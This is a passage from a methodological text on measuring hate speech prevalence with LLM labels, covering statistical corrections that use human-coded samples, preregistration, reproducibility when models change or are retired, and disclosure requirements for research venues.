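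High F1 scores gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, deciding whether schoolchildren's essays mention being a housewife, some configurations had an F1 of 0.93 but a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. The study used weighted F1, which counts each category in proportion to its size, so the score can be high even when results are bad on a rare category such as hate speech.

The researchers found no significant link between the risk and how well human coders agreed. This is weak evidence that agreement doesn't matter, because they had removed disputed texts. That left most of the tasks with perfect agreement, and only five had a known alpha below 1.

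### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Researchers can remove the bias in a prevalence estimate without finding a better model, provided they have human labels for a random subset of the collection. Let fᵢ be the model's label for post i and Yᵢ the human label, each 1 for hateful and 0 for not hateful. For every post,

Yᵢ = fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The average of the first term is known exactly, because the model has labelled all N posts. The average of the second term shows how far the model is off, and the n posts in the random subset are enough to estimate it. Adding the two averages gives

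estimated prevalence = (1/N) Σ fᵢ (all posts) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) (coded posts)

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach into a general method for averages, medians and regression coefficients. Survey statisticians have long used the version for averages under the name "difference estimator". It needs no assumption about how good the model is. Its standard error is

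√[var(Y − f)/n + var(f)/N]

If the model from the earlier example with 1,000 posts labels a very large collection with the same error rates, it flags 17% of posts, although people would call 10% hateful. Human coders then label a random sample of 200 posts. On average, they call 20 of these hateful and the model flags 34, so the model overcounts by 14 posts, or 7 percentage points. Subtracting 7 points from 17% gives a corrected estimate of 10%.

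In any one study, the 200 posts will differ somewhat from the average. The model wrongly flags 9% of all posts and misses 2%, so var(Y − f) is 0.11 − 0.07² = 0.105. The second part of the standard error is close to zero when N is very large, so the standard error is about √(0.105 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points.

| | Expected estimate | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 17% | Near 0 | Near 0 |
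| 200 human labels alone | 10% | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Plain correction | 10% | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Correction with the best weight | 10% | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |

The estimate from the model's labels alone is the most precise, but it is also the only one that is wrong. More surprisingly, the plain correction gives a slightly less precise estimate than one that ignores the model altogether.

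### Why a weak model can make things worse

The plain correction replaces the variance of the human labels with the variance of the model's errors, so it helps only if the errors vary less. It doesn't help here, because the errors have a variance of 0.105 and the human labels have a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adding a weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the model:

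estimated prevalence = (average of Y in the coded posts) + λ × [(average of f in all posts) − (average of f in the coded posts)]

The part in square brackets shows whether the coded posts are typical. If they happen to include too many flagged posts, they probably include too many hateful ones as well, and the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, while setting it to 1 gives the plain correction. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed value, so the researcher can choose the one that gives the smallest standard error. For a very large collection, this is

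λ = cov(Y, f) / var(f)

With yes-or-no labels, the formula equals the model's precision minus the share of unflagged posts that are hateful, which in the example is 0.47 − 0.02 = 0.45. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, about the same as with 290 human labels and no model.

The plain correction beats human labels alone only when the best λ is above 0.5. When hate is rare, the model's precision must therefore be above about 50%. On HateXplain, the error rates that Paschalides and colleagues reported imply a best λ of 0.53 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.44 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the plain correction would be slightly better than human labels alone with Sol and worse with Luna.

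On ordinary Twitter traffic, where 0.29% of tweets are hateful, the plain correction does much more harm. With the example model and 200 randomly chosen tweets, its standard error would be 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for human labels alone. The best weight is only 0.02, so the model adds almost nothing. Human labels alone don't solve the problem either, because more than half of such samples would contain no hateful tweets.

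In *PPI++*, the software estimates the best weight from the coded posts. For large samples, the result is guaranteed to be as good as using human labels alone. If the coded subset contains only a handful of hateful posts, both the weight and the margin of error are unreliable.

These formulas also show how closely a model's labels must match human labels. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to set a target for agreement before they start labelling, and to base it on the planned analysis instead of a conventional cutoff. If ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human labels, then n human-coded posts combined with model labels at the best weight give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − ρ²) human-coded posts alone. The example model's correlation is 0.56, and it would need to be 0.71 to halve the human coding.

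### What the correction requires

The human coders must label a random sample of the collection under study. The method also assumes that their labels are correct, so the corrected estimate repeats any systematic mistakes they make.

If the coded posts were also used to revise the prompt or train the classifier, the correction will be too weak. However, researchers who train a classifier can use the same human labels for training and correction with the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). This method gave more precise results than setting aside a fixed part of the labels for training.

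When a model refuses to label a post, a researcher can label it 0, as long as the post can still be sampled for human coding. The statistical correction then treats a wrong 0 like any other labeling error. Posts that the human coders skip are a more serious problem because the correction cannot detect the resulting bias.

### Choosing which posts people code

Oversampling posts that are likely to be hateful can also make the corrected estimate more precise. In the example, researchers could code 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts instead of 200 at random. With the right weights, the standard error falls from 1.8 to 1.5 points.

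Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced, allows this kind of unequal sampling and extends the correction to regressions. The researcher first gives every post a predicted label gᵢ, based on the LLM's label. DSL improves these predictions by learning from the coded posts how LLM labels relate to human ones, and it does so in rotation so that no post's human label influences its own prediction. The researcher then computes a corrected label:

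corrected labelᵢ = gᵢ + (Sᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if a person coded the post and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the researcher selects the post for coding. Uncoded posts keep their predicted label. Suppose people code one post in 50, and the predicted label is 1 for a post that the coder calls harmless. Its corrected label is 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. A label of −49 makes no sense for a single post, but it also accounts for the same mistake on 49 posts that nobody checked, and the average over all posts comes out right. The researcher can use the corrected labels as the outcome in a linear regression.

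According to Baumann and colleagues, DSL stays valid even if the LLM's labels are badly biased, provided that each post's selection probability is known and not too close to zero.

Confidence-driven inference (CDI), by Gligorić and colleagues, also selects which posts people should code. The LLM labels each post and gives a probability that its label is right. After people have coded a first batch, a small program learns to predict the LLM's errors from its labels and stated confidence. The program then selects more posts for coding, with probability proportional to the predicted error. The version that Baumann and colleagues tested started with 25 posts and mixed in 10% random selection so that every post had a chance of being chosen. The final estimate corrects for the unequal selection probabilities and uses a weight like λ to limit its reliance on the LLM.

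CDI's estimate remains unbiased even if the LLM's stated confidence is inaccurate. If the confidence is uninformative, the estimate is less precise because people code the wrong posts. This matters because the models in the study were poorly calibrated, though GPT-4o was better than most.

### What correction costs

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing some of the LLM's labels with human ones, without a correction, left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no LLM gave a rate of around 10%. Confidence-driven inference (CDI) reduced it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning (DSL) also reduced it substantially.

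But the corrected methods missed many more real effects than the uncorrected mixture, in some cases by 60 percentage points. Much of this loss is unavoidable. The uncorrected mixture finds more real effects partly because it declares more differences significant, whether they are real or not. With only a few hundred human labels, a realistic margin of error is too wide to support a claim about a small difference.

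Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hate from 10% to 12% of posts. With human labels alone, this takes about 3,800 coded posts from each period. Adding the example model's labels at the best weight reduces this to about 2,600 human-coded posts. That saves almost a third of the coding, which is useful but much less than researchers may expect from automatic labels.

With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. The researchers conclude that people should collect as many expert labels as they can. That is good advice, but the comparison may somewhat understate how much the corrections can help. The largest datasets had only about 10,000 texts, and the study allowed human labels to cover up to 70% of a dataset. A model can add little when people have already labeled much of a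 collection. It can add more in a collection of millions of posts, although its correlation with the human labels still limits how much.

The method of choosing posts for human coding made little difference in these tests, though this probably wouldn't hold for very rare hate. Using the human labels to pick the best of the 18 models lowered the overall risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

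### When a post has no single right label

All these corrections assume that each post has one correct label and that the coders know it. When two careful readings of the codebook lead to different labels, researchers can use the ambiguity-aware bounds that Nakamura and colleagues propose. They then report the range of results that all defensible labels would allow, rather than a single estimate.

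Let Aᵢ be 1 if a post is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear, and let Ŷᵢ be the label it received. The prevalence then lies between

(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ and (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ]

Counting every ambiguous post as harmless gives a lower bound on the prevalence of hateful posts, and counting them all as hateful gives an upper bound. If 80 of 1,000 posts are clearly hateful and 60 are ambiguous, the prevalence is between 8% and 14%. The width of the range equals the share of posts that are ambiguous.

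Nobody can review a million posts for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between several LLMs as a first guess, Âᵢ. People review a random sample, and the researcher corrects the guess in the same way as DSL corrects a label:

Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ / π)(Aᵢ − Âᵢ)

Suppose the LLMs disagree about 9% of all posts. In a random sample of 200, they disagree about 18, but the reviewers consider only 12 ambiguous. The reviewers' share is 3 points lower, so subtracting 3 points from the 9% for all posts gives an estimated 6% that are ambiguous. Reviewers should count a post as ambiguous when in doubt, because missing an ambiguous post makes the range too narrow, while including a clear one only makes it wider than necessary. The simple formula also assumes that the labels of clear posts are correct, but an extended version uses the reviewed sample to correct for errors in those labels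 too.

The researchers applied the bounds to a study of which countries present climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. Of the 200 passages they reviewed, 24 were ambiguous. A regression on the LLM labels and a DSL correction both gave fairly precise estimates. The bounds were much wider, and some defensible ways of labelling the ambiguous passages reversed the direction of the effect.

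Bounds describe the worst case, which makes them hard to use for comparisons. If the prevalence is between 8% and 14% in each of two communities, the difference could be anything from −6 to +6 points. The extremes require every ambiguous post to be hateful in one community and harmless in the other, which is hardly plausible if both use similar language. Bounds can also be too wide when hate is rare. If 0.2% of posts are clearly hateful and 1% are ambiguous, the upper bound is six times the lower one. A range that wide is mainly useful as a sign that the codebook needs improvement.

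Egami and colleagues offer a less drastic option when several people have coded each post. The researcher picks one coder's label at random for each post, runs the analysis, repeats this many times and pools the results. Nakamura and colleagues accept this method when a post has a right answer but coders are unsure of it. They object to it when both answers are defensible, because the pooled result then depends on how much weight each answer happens to get.

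### Matching the method to the aim

| Aim | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Prevalence in one collection | Correction with the best weight, oversampling likely hate if it is rare |
| Difference between groups or periods | The same correction within each group, with coded posts from every group |
| Regression with several variables | DSL, or the regression version in *PPI++* |
| Very little time for human coding | CDI, if the model's stated confidence helps to find its errors |
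| A new claim about a small collection | Human labels alone |
| A category that careful coders read differently | Ambiguity-aware bounds, next to a corrected estimate |
| A search for patterns worth studying | Uncorrected labels, followed by a proper test on other posts |

When a study compares groups, one correction for the whole collection isn't enough. It would remove the model's average error but leave the difference in errors between the groups, which creates a false result. Trends over time have the same problem, so each period needs its own coded posts.

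Baumann and colleagues suggest mixing human and LLM labels without a correction when missing a real effect would be worse than a false positive, for instance in replication studies. That seems risky, because a replication with a false positive rate of 30% or more would appear to confirm many wrong findings. Uncorrected labels are safer for early exploration, where a later test can catch the mistakes.

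Researchers should report both the corrected and uncorrected estimates. The gap between them shows how much the model's errors affect this result, which readers can't tell from an F1 score.

### Registering the configuration in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan of a study before seeing its results. For LLM labelling, the plan should fix the hypotheses, the model version, the exact prompt, the temperature, how to treat refusals and invalid answers, how many posts people will code, how the researcher will select those posts, and the correction method. The best time to register is after the pilot, once the prompt is final, and before the model labels the full collection.

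The argument for registration is that without it, researchers can easily pick a convenient configuration and leave little trace of having done so. Human coding also involves choices, but hiring and training a new team for every attempt is slow and expensive, while trying another prompt takes minutes. Researchers may do this in good faith, believing that an unexpected result came from a flawed prompt.

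Registering one model and one prompt in advance prevents researchers from choosing a configuration for its results. Honest researchers still face the error rates measured by Baumann and colleagues, unless the plan also includes a correction. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering several configurations and reporting the results from all of them. Even requiring the same result from two prompts or two models makes manipulation harder. With the seven best models, a researcher could produce a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses if one configuration was enough, 59% if the same result had to appear with at least two prompts, and 61% if it had to appear with at least two models.

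Agreement across configurations is still weaker evidence than a human-coded sample, because models can share a bias. In Törnberg's dialect test, 18 of the 19 models did. A researcher comparing two communities could register all 18 models, report every result and find the same false difference each time.

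## Keeping results reproducible when models change

Registering a model and a prompt helps other researchers only if they can still run that model. They may not get the original labels, because the same fixed version can label a post differently on a second run, and the provider can put a new model behind an old name or withdraw the model. After a withdrawal, nobody can repeat the labelling, but another model may still lead to the same finding.

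### Why labels vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, identical requests can give different labels, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can vary, and rounding can make the result depend on that order. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

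An LLM adds up thousands of numbers to produce each token, and a graphics processor splits these sums into parts. Providers save time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the sums are split and therefore the order of addition. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports an analysis in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab names this as a primary reason why most LLM services give varying answers. A post's label can therefore depend on how busy the service was. Successive requests may also go to different processors, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out.

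The resulting differences are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured them on competition mathematics problems, using BF16, a common 16-bit number format. When the batch size changed, the probability of the most likely token typically varied by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Changing the number of processors had a similar effect in BF16, and the effect was 4 to 11 times smaller in FP16, a format that stores more digits.

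When a model's probabilities shift slightly, borderline posts are the most likely to change label. A drop of half a percentage point changes the label of a post that the model considers 50.1% likely to be hateful, but not one at 99%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the probabilities also shift most between 20% and 80%, and hardly move near 0% or 100%. Models that reason before answering are less predictable, because one changed word early on can send the reasoning in another direction and change the label of even a fairly clear post.

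### How often labels change between runs

*Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) has the best measurements of how often models label the same text differently when asked again. Eight open-weight models classified sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to any of several hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label all 100 times. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within individual companies, so using a single company would not have solved the problem. On the researchers' own hardware, every sentence got the same label every time at temperature zero.

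Requiring 100 identical labels in a row is a strict test. If each run had a 1.3% chance of giving a sentence an unusual label, only 27% of sentences would pass, even though any two runs would disagree on fewer than 3% of all sentences. The 26% figure is therefore a reason to store the labels, but only weak evidence that a prevalence estimate would change much, because changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out, as with the refusal labels described in the section on choosing a model.

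Running a model on one's own hardware gives repeatable labels only while the software stays the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, against a reference program. They kept the model's parameters, the prompts and the processor fixed, sent one request at a time and set the temperature to zero. Repeated runs with the same engine mostly produced identical scores on the mathematics, science and coding tests, but scores differed by up to 16.6 percentage points between engines. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 78% of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 62% with the Ollama engine. The two gave different answers to 27% of the problems.

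That was the worst case; Qwen3 30B's scores on the same problems differed by only 0.1 points across all the engines. Pape and colleagues traced the gaps partly to default settings, which a user can correct, and partly to rounding. Their tasks also required long answers, in which an early change affects everything that follows. A single-token label leaves much less room for this, so the choice of engine probably matters most for researchers who let a model reason before labelling.

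### When the model behind a name changes

Providers usually offer a model under two kinds of name. "gpt-4o" is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a snapshot, which doesn't change. A script that uses the alias keeps working after an update, and nothing in its output shows that the model has changed. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found that 72 of 200 open-source projects built on LLMs didn't fix the version they used.

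Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, show what such vagueness can hide in hate speech research. They rebuilt a published method for detecting new waves of hate on Twitter. The original paper had named the model only as GPT-4. The method finds new targets and insulting terms in the posts and adds them to the prompt. An LLM then answers a series of questions before labelling a tweet as hateful or not. The test tweets concerned COVID-19 vaccines, the attack on the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. They ran the method with three OpenAI model versions, using the same small model to check the new terms each time.

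They report accuracy, precision and recall, which together are enough to recover the share of hateful tweets in the test set:

p = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

For the oldest version this is 0.113 / 0.301 = 0.375, and the other two versions give the same result. Human coders had therefore labelled about 37.5% of the tweets hateful. The share that each version flags is p × recall / precision. All the published figures fit a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful, or some multiple of that, which gives these counts:

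| Version | Tweets flagged | Hateful tweets among them | Precision | Recall | Share reported as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 147 | 128 | 87% | 82% | 35% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 67 | 64 | 96% | 41% | 16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 109 | 96 | 88% | 62% | 26% |

If a research group switched from the first version to the second halfway through a study, the amount of content labelled hateful would fall by more than half, even if what people wrote had not changed.

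Much of the gap seems to come from differences in how the versions interpret "hate". One tweet insulted an unvaccinated person with obscenities, and the human label was "hate". The oldest version treated it as an attack on the identity of anti-vaxxers. GPT-4.1 identified the insults but classified the tweet as toxic rather than hateful, because it didn't incite violence or hatred. Both interpretations are defensible, and an explicit rule about which groups the definition covers would probably have brought them closer. Evertz and colleagues expect that a more tailored prompt could correct much of the difference.

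The results show how different a study's numbers could be if readers know only that it used "GPT-4" or something close to it. They don't measure the effect of a provider silently updating an alias, because GPT-4.1 is a different model from GPT-4 with its own name, and gpt-4-0125-preview was a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor. All three versions are now old, and nobody has repeated the test on the models researchers would choose today.

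### Perspective, a tool that changed and is closing

The clearest case of silent updates is the Perspective API, a toxicity scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and offered for free. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time, but researchers could not choose a version or see a list of changes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study the service.

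A team led by Luiza Pozzobon showed this effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 text fragments published with their original Perspective scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 fragments went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic fragments fell by 49%, although the texts had not changed.

Published comparisons have mixed old and new Perspective scores. HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models, used Perspective to measure how toxic their output was, and scored each model when it was added. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023) reports that the ranking changed when the output of all 37 models was rescored on the same date. One OpenAI model moved from 34th to 23rd place, even though the benchmark was less than six months old. GPT-3's score on another measure,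 based on the most toxic of its 25 replies to each toxic prompt, fell from 0.75 to 0.62. Comparing a new model's fresh score with GPT-3's published one would therefore have overstated the new model's improvement over GPT-3.

A study of hate over time can go wrong in the same way if it scores each month's posts as they arrive. Scoring the whole collection within a few days avoids most of the problem, but the researcher then cannot add later months without rescoring the earlier ones.

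Jigsaw had a good reason to retrain its model, since slurs and coded language keep changing. A frozen model rates an old post the same way every time, but it will miss more and more new terms, so its recall may be lower for more recent posts. Neither a frozen nor a retrained model measures hate equally well in every period, which is another reason to have people code posts from each period.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rescore a text or check a published score. This affects studies that relied on it, such as Hickey and colleagues' study of hate speech on X. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets so that researchers can compare a replacement with the original. The release contains identifiers and scores but no texts, so researchers have to obtain each dataset from its source, and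 some of the posts have probably disappeared from the platforms. The released scores also cannot be used to label new posts, which is why Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to publish the model versions and the guidelines its coders followed.

They warn that the same problem could occur with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. It is also free and has a fixed set of categories, and researchers reach it through an alias, "omni-moderation-latest", so the underlying model may change.

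### When the provider withdraws the model

Using a dated snapshot protects a study from unannounced updates to the model, but the provider can still retire the snapshot. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Codex, a model for writing code that nearly a hundred papers had used, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Providers now publish retirement dates for many of their models, and researchers should check these before choosing one. The model needs to remain available through peer review as well as labelling, because a reviewer may ask for a further test a year after the first run.

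Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, build retirement into the design of a study. Their workflow, SILICON, starts with the steps that earlier sections described, from revising the codebook to comparing several models. If the best model is a closed one, the researcher then looks for an open-weight backup that does as well on the same texts. A logistic regression compares the models:

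log[P(match) / P(no match)] = α₀ + α₁(model 1) + α₂(model 2) + …

A "match" means that a model gives a text the same label as the human coders, and each α measures how a model's agreement with the coders differs from the baseline model's. The standard errors account for all the models labelling the same texts. Cheng and colleagues count an open model as a suitable backup for a closed one if the confidence interval for the difference between them includes zero. They tested nine tasks, mostly from business research, and at least one open-weight model met this criterion in every task where a closed model did best.

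A small sample can easily fail to detect a real difference between the original model and its backup. Cheng and colleagues consider 100 to 200 texts typically enough. Suppose that on 20% of texts, one of the two models matches the coders and the other doesn't. With 200 texts, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is then about 6 percentage points, so a backup that is 5 points worse would usually pass. A stricter test sets the largest acceptable loss in accuracy beforehand and requires the whole confidence interval to stay within it. Showing that two equally good models differ by less than 5 points would take nearly 700 texts.

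The test also compares accuracy, which barely reflects how well a model labels a rare category and doesn't show whether it flags too much or too little. For hate speech, the researcher should compare recall and the false-positive rate separately and check what share of posts each model flags.

One of the nine tasks involves hate. The models sorted posts from Gab into hate speech, fear speech, both or neither. GPT-4o did best, with a kappa of 0.47, and the best open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.39. All seven models missed the target of 0.5 that Cheng and colleagues had set, so a backup for any of them would be of little use on this task.

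### Repeating the labels or repeating the finding

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, distinguish replicability from robustness, two aims that researchers often confuse. A result is replicable if the same data, code and model produce it again, and robust if other reasonable models lead to a similar finding, though some fields use these words differently. Once a provider has withdrawn a model, researchers can test only robustness.

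In a 2024 paper, Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months with several models and with crowd workers. The labels from commercial models varied considerably, enough to change estimates and their statistical significance. They varied more from round to round than the crowd's labels did, whereas labels from an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own computer varied less. They conclude that nobody can regenerate a commercial LLM's output exactly and that the results depend on a tool that may disappear. Crowd coding isn't exactly repeatable either, since nobody can hire the same crowd twice, but a new crowd gives roughly the same averages.

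Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison is uneven because it sets several models against a single pool of workers. Several pools, or several teams of research assistants with different training, might vary as much as the models do. The objection is fair, particularly since individual coders often change their own labels within weeks, and it weakens the claim that people are the more robust instrument. It doesn't alter the findings that a commercial model's labels drifted within months and that a local model's labels hardly changed. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera themselves take these findings as a reason to prefer open-weight models.

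A change of model can make a finding about how common hate is unreliable without affecting a finding about whether it has risen or fallen. In the test by Evertz and colleagues, the counts imply false-positive rates of 7.3% for the oldest version, 1.2% for the preview and 5.0% for GPT-4.1. If those rates and each model's recall stayed constant, a true rise of 10 percentage points in hate would appear as a rise of 7.5, 4.0 and 5.7 points respectively. All three would show an increase, but the estimates of its size would differ, and the estimates of how common hate was to begin with would differ even more.

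However, changing the model can sometimes change the direction of a result. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* examines a very different use of LLM labels, rating how strongly AI affects the tasks that make up people's jobs. Three leading models applied the same rules to the same tasks and agreed on as few as 57% of them. The estimated effect on county-level employment was negative and significant or positive and not significant, depending on the model. The same could happen in a hate speech study if the models differ in how they treat the groups it compares.

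Because identical labels are often impossible to reproduce, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a looser standard for replication. The original team runs its model several times and reports the average and the spread. A replication succeeds if its results fall within a margin that the researchers set in advance, for example two standard deviations. This suits models whose output is partly random, but the spread between runs can be a misleading basis for the margin. In their own tests, the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored an F1 of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on three runs of a task about political advertising. Two standard deviations come to about 0.002, so a replication that scored 0.52 would fail even though the difference is too small to matter to readers. A better margin is the largest difference that would leave the study's conclusion unchanged.

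### Fixing the model in place

Researchers can rule out most unannounced changes at no cost by calling a dated snapshot of the model and setting the temperature explicitly. The provider can still retire the snapshot or alter the system that runs it.

Researchers can watch for such changes by labelling a fixed control set of a few hundred posts at regular intervals, much as Pozzobon recommends for benchmarks that use Perspective. If two runs usually differ on 5 of 500 labels and one month's run differs on 40, something has changed, and the researcher should relabel the earlier posts. The set should include many borderline posts, because their labels change first. Tracking the model's output probabilities is more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does this with prompts as short as the letter "x" and tests statistically whether the probabilities have shifted. This method works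 only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and many don't.

An archived open-weight model gives stronger protection, because no company can change or withdraw the researcher's copy. Fang and colleagues recommend running such models locally for projects that need to last. Because inference engines differ, the archive needs more than the model file. It also needs the quantization, the number format, the engine's name, version and full settings, and the type and number of processors. It's best to store the software itself, ideally in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, and 44 of them had received no updates for six months. Even a complete archive may be hard to run on the hardware available in ten years. The best open-weight model may also be less accurate than a closed one.

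### Keeping the outputs

Whatever model they use, researchers should save its raw output for every post, including refusals and malformed answers, along with the date and the model name that the service returned. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* notes that economists mostly use online services to acquire and encode data, and that they can preserve the results like any other data. With the stored labels, other researchers can look for labelling errors and repeat every later step of the analysis exactly, even after the model is gone. But they can't use the stored labels to check that the stated model produced them, or to find out how it would have labelled other posts.

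Running the model several times on part of the collection shows how much of the uncertainty is random. Three to five runs on a thousand posts are usually affordable. The researcher should also repeat the final analysis with each set of labels, because F1 can stay steady even when labels change on the few posts that determine a regression coefficient. But all the runs share the model's systematic errors, so averaging them doesn't remove those errors.

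### Bridging from the old model to the new one

The most useful safeguard is to have the old and new models label the same set of posts, and to have people code some of those posts too. Suppose a group has tracked hate with gpt-4-0613 and has to move to GPT-4.1. On the tweets that Evertz and colleagues used, gpt-4-0613 flags 35.3% and GPT-4.1 flags 26.2%. Without posts labelled by both models, the group would see a 9-point fall and couldn't tell whether it came from a change in what people post or from the change of model.

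But the gap between two models depends on prevalence, just like the false difference between two communities, so the group can't add 9 points to every later figure. With the same error rates, the gap shrinks from 9.1 points at a prevalence of 37.5% to 2.5 points at 1%. The overlap must therefore come from the group's own collection, and from every period or community that the study compares. It can be large, since it takes no human coding. If the old model is still running, the group can have both models label 10,000 recent posts. If it isn't, the new model can label old posts whose original labels the group has kept.

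Labelling the same posts with two models shows how much the models differ, but not which is closer to the codebook. That requires human labels. If the human-coded posts are a random sample, they also make the choice of model much less important. With the correction from the previous section, all three OpenAI versions would give an estimate of 37.5% on average, and the choice of version would affect only the precision. Combined with 200 human labels at the best weight, the oldest version gives about the same precision as 470 human labels alone, GPT-4.1 about the same as 330, and the preview about the same as 280. A group that corrects its estimates this way can change models without a break in the series, although the margin of error may widen.

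Researchers can compare the old and new models on the same posts only if they still have the text, which older studies often lack. Many public datasets contain only identifiers, and posts disappear when users delete them or platforms suspend accounts. If the new model can label only the posts that are still online, that sample may differ in content from the one the old model labelled. Researchers should therefore keep the text of the human-coded posts in secure storage, as far as the platform's terms and privacy law allow, along with the codebook so that new coders can extend the sample.

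## What to disclose and what research venues require

Stored outputs and archived models help other researchers only if the paper identifies them, which authors often fail to do. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) recorded every model used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of natural language processing research. Only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic specified an exact snapshot. By June 2026, a third of the papers that used these models relied on at least one that its provider had shut down.

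The audit covers every use of a model, so the share could differ for labelling alone. Dong and colleagues used an LLM to read the papers. In a manual check of 100 papers, about 95% of the models it extracted were correct, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

### Writing help and measuring instruments

A researcher who uses a chatbot to polish an abstract and one who uses it to label a million posts could both truthfully write "we used an LLM in this research." That one-line acknowledgement is enough for polishing an abstract, which doesn't change the data. It gives readers almost no information about the labeling, where the model's output is the data.

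The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scientific society, has detailed rules for writing help. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) does not require authors to disclose spell checkers, grammar checkers or predictive typing, but it does require them to disclose text and research ideas that a model generated. None of these rules covers a model that labels data, although the policy encourages authors who need LLMs for their research to choose open ones.

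The ACL policy's general rules on scientific integrity matter more for LLM labels. They forbid omitting results in a way that misleads readers, which could apply to a team that tries ten prompts and reports only the one with a significant result. Using an evaluation measure without acknowledging its known flaws can also count as a breach, so a paper that reports only accuracy for a rare category may be at risk. Authors who promise data or code must release it by publication. ACL can respond to breaches with a public correction or, in rare cases, a retraction.

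By contrast, the Association for Computing Machinery's 2026 authorship policy requires authors to disclose AI used in the research itself but not AI used only to help with writing, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025). This rule is more useful for a hate speech study because it covers the model that labels the data, whose errors can change the findings.

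### The ARR checklist

The main natural language processing conferences share a peer-review system called ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors who submit a paper complete its Responsible NLP Research checklist, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and pointing to the section of the paper that gives the details. In the version online in May 2026, no question is specifically about using a model as an annotator, but several general questions apply.

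| Question | Subject | What it covers in an LLM-labelled study |
|---|---|---|
| B1–B6 | Data, code and models used or created | Sources, licences, platform terms, privacy, languages, number of posts |
| C1 | Model size and computing | Parameter count and the computing used for all runs, including discarded ones |
| C2 | Experimental setup | Settings tried, and the data used to choose between them |
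| C3 | Descriptive statistics | Margins of error, and whether results come from one run or several |
| C4 | Existing software packages | Versions and parameter settings of the software that ran or scored the model |
| D1–D5 | Human annotators | Instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics review and demographics of the human coders |
| E1 | AI assistants in research, coding or writing | The fact that the authors used an LLM, and for what |

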